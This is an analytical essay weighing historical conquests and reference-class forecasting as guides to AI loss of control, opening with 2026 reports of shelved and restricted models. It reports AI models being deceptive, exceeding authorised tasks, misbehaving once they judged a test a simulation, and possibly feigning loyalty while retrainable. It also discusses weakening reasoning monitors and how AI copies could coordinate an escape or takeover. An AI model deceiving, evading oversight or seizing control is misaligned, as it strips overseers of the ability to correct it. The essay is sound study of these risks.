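In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release the next month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up some revenue and prestige because a model did not obey well enough, the kind of decision pessimists expect competition to prevent.

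OpenAI gave up little, however, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic had made a similar choice in April, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards. Companies have therefore shown that they will delay a model for a month or two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, apparently doubts that such decisions are enough. Kahn reports that Pachocki called in September for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

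Legislators have acted more slowly to keep AI under human control than to stop particular abuses. In the European Union, a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits, and the postponed duties include ensuring that a person can oversee and stop them. China's economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

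The American and Chinese governments have both endorsed human control in general terms. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said AI should remain "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

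A written promise would be only slightly stronger. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden publicly agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check. "Involved" could also mean little more than an officer taking a few seconds to approve whatever target the software proposes. Still, both governments have accepted a standard that other countries and their own officials can hold them to, and in September they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

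### Testing systems more capable than the testers

Anthropic's staff could work out what their models had done because they could follow the transcripts, but they still misjudged them at first. A system much more capable than its overseers might act for purposes no person could recognise. Pachocki expects this to become a serious limit. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* summarises his warning that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as models advance.

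Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. The newer Claude models misbehaved in the recreated incident only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. They might have behaved better in a real system, or they might have told themselves that it was a simulation too, as Mythos 5 did. A loyal system and a disloyal one waiting for a better opportunity would both obey while people could easily retrain them. Al-Salih's slave soldiers obeyed him until he died, and no record of their service would have shown that they would kill his son.

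The failures are no better a guide to the distant future. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined from one released model to the next, and that extra alignment training reduced it further. If this continues, far more capable systems might be less reckless than today's. But training would have to improve faster than the results become harder to check. Two years of data on systems that people can still mostly understand cannot show whether it will.

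No one has yet tested how easily people could take back authority from a system they depend on. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because no hospital, bank or ministry was using it. A government that had run its tax office on AI for twenty years and had long ago stopped training people to do the work would find it much harder to switch the system off.

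## How far the historical comparisons apply to machines

A forecast based on past cases can go wrong if the cases are not typical of the past, or if machines differ from earlier holders of power in ways that change the result.

### Lists of disasters

Many people encounter the historical claim as a list of examples. One catalogue from 2026 describes thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with past cases of serious harm, ranging from the conquest of Mexico and the East India Company to invasive rats, cancer cells and Soviet crop science. The catalogue is meant to show that worries about superintelligence follow patterns that have already done damage, and it does. But it was not meant to include strong parties that did little harm, so readers can't use it to estimate how often such parties cause serious harm.

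If a list includes some good outcomes, a reader can correct it by estimating how strongly it favours bad ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 cases on a list ended badly, and a bad case was three times as likely as any other to get onto the list. If the list caught 30% of bad cases and 10% of the others, there must have been about 267 bad cases (80 ÷ 0.3) and 200 others (20 ÷ 0.1). The true rate is then 267 ÷ 467, or about 57%. The general rule is

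true odds = listed odds ÷ selection ratio,

where the odds are the number of bad cases for every other case, and the selection ratio is how many times likelier a bad case is to appear on the list. With a ratio of ten, the true rate would be only 29%. The bias can also run the other way, because some peoples vanished without leaving a record. If bad cases were half as likely to appear as others, the true rate would be 89%. No one knows the ratio for the examples people cite about AI. A list that contains only disasters is beyond correction, since it would look the same whether 5% or 95% of all cases had ended badly.

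Political scientists use the term "selecting on the dependent variable" for the mistake of choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes retested three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome and reached different conclusions each time. For example, repressing trade unions seemed to have helped several Asian economies grow fast, but the link disappeared when Geddes looked at developing countries in general.

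The choice of cases can mislead even people who only want to know how something happens, according to *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies. Most successful conquests involved local allies, but so did some failed expeditions, so a reader has to study both to learn whether the allies made the difference. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases and found that some led to the right conclusion about causes much more reliably than others.

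To make an unbiased list of historical cases, researchers would have to decide what counts as a case before looking at how any of them ended. They would include cases in which strong societies left weaker neighbours alone. They would need a measure of capability that does not depend on who won, because people tend to call the winner more capable afterwards. They would judge every case by the same outcomes after the same number of years. They would not treat Pizarro's conquest as fully separate from that of Cortés, because Pizarro copied him.

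No existing dataset meets all these conditions. Archigos covers political leaders however they left office, but it does not record whether their successors were more capable. The Correlates of War project lists wars since 1816 with at least 1,000 deaths in battle, so it leaves out peoples who submitted peacefully and small groups like the Moriori. Anthropologists chose the 186 societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample to be as independent as possible, but they could choose only from societies that somebody had described in detail.

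### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past events, called a reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies this method to AI that surpasses people, using six reference classes: the arrival of more intelligent species, known threats of human extinction, the power of governments and companies, earlier inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products. None of them covers conquests or rulers displaced by their servants.

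Different ways of combining these classes gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the expected share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and full of judgment calls, but notes that the figures for control are far higher than those for extinction.

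Much of the uncertainty comes from choosing whether to compare a superintelligence with humans, great apes or all primates. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans reached them. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. Averaged over all eight, the rate is about 6%. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes the related point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

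Earlier inventions raise another difficulty. None has wiped out humanity, but a base rate of zero would be too confident. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical assumption that gives

estimated risk = (extinctions + 0.5) ÷ (inventions + 1).

If there had been seven dangerous inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next invention would be about 6%. With 81 inventions, it would be 0.6%. Freitas-Groff's estimates cover roughly this range. The result therefore depends on how finely one divides the history of technology, such as whether all nuclear weapons count as one invention or several. The record could also only ever show zero extinctions, because no one would survive to record one.

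Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer a comparison with another that suits it better. Freitas-Groff replies that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a forecaster relies on. For example, people who put most weight on what humans did to other animals should be more worried than people who put most weight on earlier inventions.

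Defining probability differently would not remove the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also affect the main alternatives to defining probability as frequency, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, though philosophers often treat it as a difficulty only for the frequency definition. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer can check its forecasts against thousands of drivers and adjust them, but humanity may get only one transition to superintelligence, so forecasters would have no earlier ones on which to test their methods.

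### What an analogy can establish

People may cite the same conquest for different purposes. Freitas-Groff uses past events as evidence of how likely an outcome is. Kokotajlo makes a weaker claim about the conquistadors, writing that they do not "prove anything about AI" but are suggestive. Their conquests can refute the claim that a small force never takes over a large society, since a single counterexample is enough, even a selectively chosen one. But they refute it only for conflicts between humans.

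Others reject such arguments as speculation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the reasoning of Marc Andreessen, an investor who says that arguments for catastrophe from AI cannot be tested, with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes a specific way an AI system could escape control and improve itself unobserved. It concludes that they disagree partly about what counts as evidence, as well as about the future. A historical comparison will not settle this disagreement, because one side may accept the history and still deny that it applies to machines.

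Philosophers have studied when such a comparison applies to a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form: two things are alike in known ways and one has a further feature, so the other probably or possibly has it too. Sometimes the conclusion is only that the possibility deserves investigation. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed several things the planets share with the Earth, such as orbiting the Sun and turning on an axis, and thought it reasonable to suppose that they might be inhabited. An extra resemblance can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support life. Mars today is also frozen, but because cold makes life harder, the argument is stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago.

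The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives two better tests for an analogy, from the philosopher Paul Bartha. In the known case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the result, and the new case must have no known difference that would break that connection. Bartha thinks analogies can be useful where ordinary evidence is scarce or unavailable, as it is for superintelligence.

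The epidemics in the Americas don't apply to machines, because computers carry no germs. The settlers' seizure of land in Tasmania may apply, since machines could also have a use for resources that people need. The replacement of horses by tractors applies only if people can't live off their property, because horses had none.

These tests still require judgment. In *Analogy*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton writes that attempts to find formal rules for good analogies have had mixed success at best. He thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the things compared, so anyone who uses history to forecast AI has to study the machines as well as the history.

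A historical comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz found that the comparison supplied concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals, none of which require a close match, although many critics dismiss it because the technologies differ so much. For instance, controls on nuclear weapons rely partly on tracking uranium. Researchers who looked for an equivalent in AI settled on advanced chips, then noticed that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that someone can copy a finished model without making more chips. Hatz also reports that these researchers acknowledge limits to their work, including a biased historical record and the inability to rerun history.

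Some critics would rather give up analogies and argue directly about how AI systems work. They suspect that people choose comparisons for effect. Someone who warns that AI is like a chimpanzee raised in a human home, friendly until it grows up and attacks, could equally have compared it to a golden retriever, which stays friendly. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced policy. The critics are right that a vivid image is not evidence, but superintelligent machines do not exist yet, so people who argue directly also have to assume that these machines will resemble something, usually today's systems. History is more useful for suggesting causes to look for in machines than for estimating probabilities.

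### How machines differ from earlier holders of power

People design and train AI systems, whereas the Aztecs had no influence over how Cortés was raised. Developers can test a system before giving it any power, repeat an incident with one detail changed, and retrain the system afterwards. People also own the computers at the start, and they have had more warning than most conquered peoples did. These advantages make people less likely to lose control or be treated harshly than the history of conquest would suggest, as long as the training works. That condition matters because current systems sometimes exceed their instructions.

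Copies of an AI system may act together more reliably than people can. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, each has an 80% chance of joining, and a single refusal would ruin it. If the officers decide independently, all ten will join only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten copies that always make the same decision would all join 80% of the time. Divisions among the powerful have often protected the weak. Rivalry between Britain and France, for example, helped Siam stay independent. Copies might have no such divisions. Copying also helps people in one way, since a test that exposes a fault in one copy may expose it in all of them. On balance, copying makes control easier to lose, though less so if people use several different systems to check one another.

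Machines do not eat, so they need not compete with people for farmland, but they do need electricity, metals and places to put computers. Human conquerors had a reason to keep a country habitable, because they had to breathe the same air and drink the same water as the people they ruled. Machines would have much less reason to do so.

The gap in capability between machines and people may be wider than any between human groups. This makes a loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to check the machines' work or to catch up with them, as Japan caught up with the Western powers. It is less clear how the gap would affect the way machines treat people. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a thousandth of its output would be enough to give everyone their present standard of living. But machines would still need some reason to provide it, and they would have less to fear from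 people if they didn't.

Many people who lost power in the past kept some leverage because their new rulers needed them, as Spain needed Tlaxcalan soldiers. Machines that could do all the work and fighting would remove that protection, so people would probably fare worse under them than the historical record suggests. Citizens of the Gulf states live well without such leverage, but their rulers have social ties to them that machines may lack.

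People who lost power in the past also often recovered some autonomy. India became independent 190 years after the East India Company's victory in Bengal. By then, two world wars had weakened Britain, and Indians had organised a mass movement using ideas and institutions they shared with their rulers. Machines might not weaken one another through war, and they would have no voters at home to object to their rule. They might also improve faster than people could learn from them. People could therefore find it harder to regain control from machines than colonies did from empires, so the recovery of former colonies is a doubtful guide to what would happen under machine rule.

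The differences on each side can't simply be added up, any more than the resemblances can, because they affect one another. If training reliably gives machines aims that people would endorse, copying the machines spreads those aims, and their much greater capability makes them more helpful. If training fails, copying and greater capability make the failure harder to stop. Human history has few cases in which the weaker party shaped the stronger one's loyalties in advance. The closest is probably Egypt's slave soldiers, whose loyalty to the sultan who had trained them did not extend to his successors.
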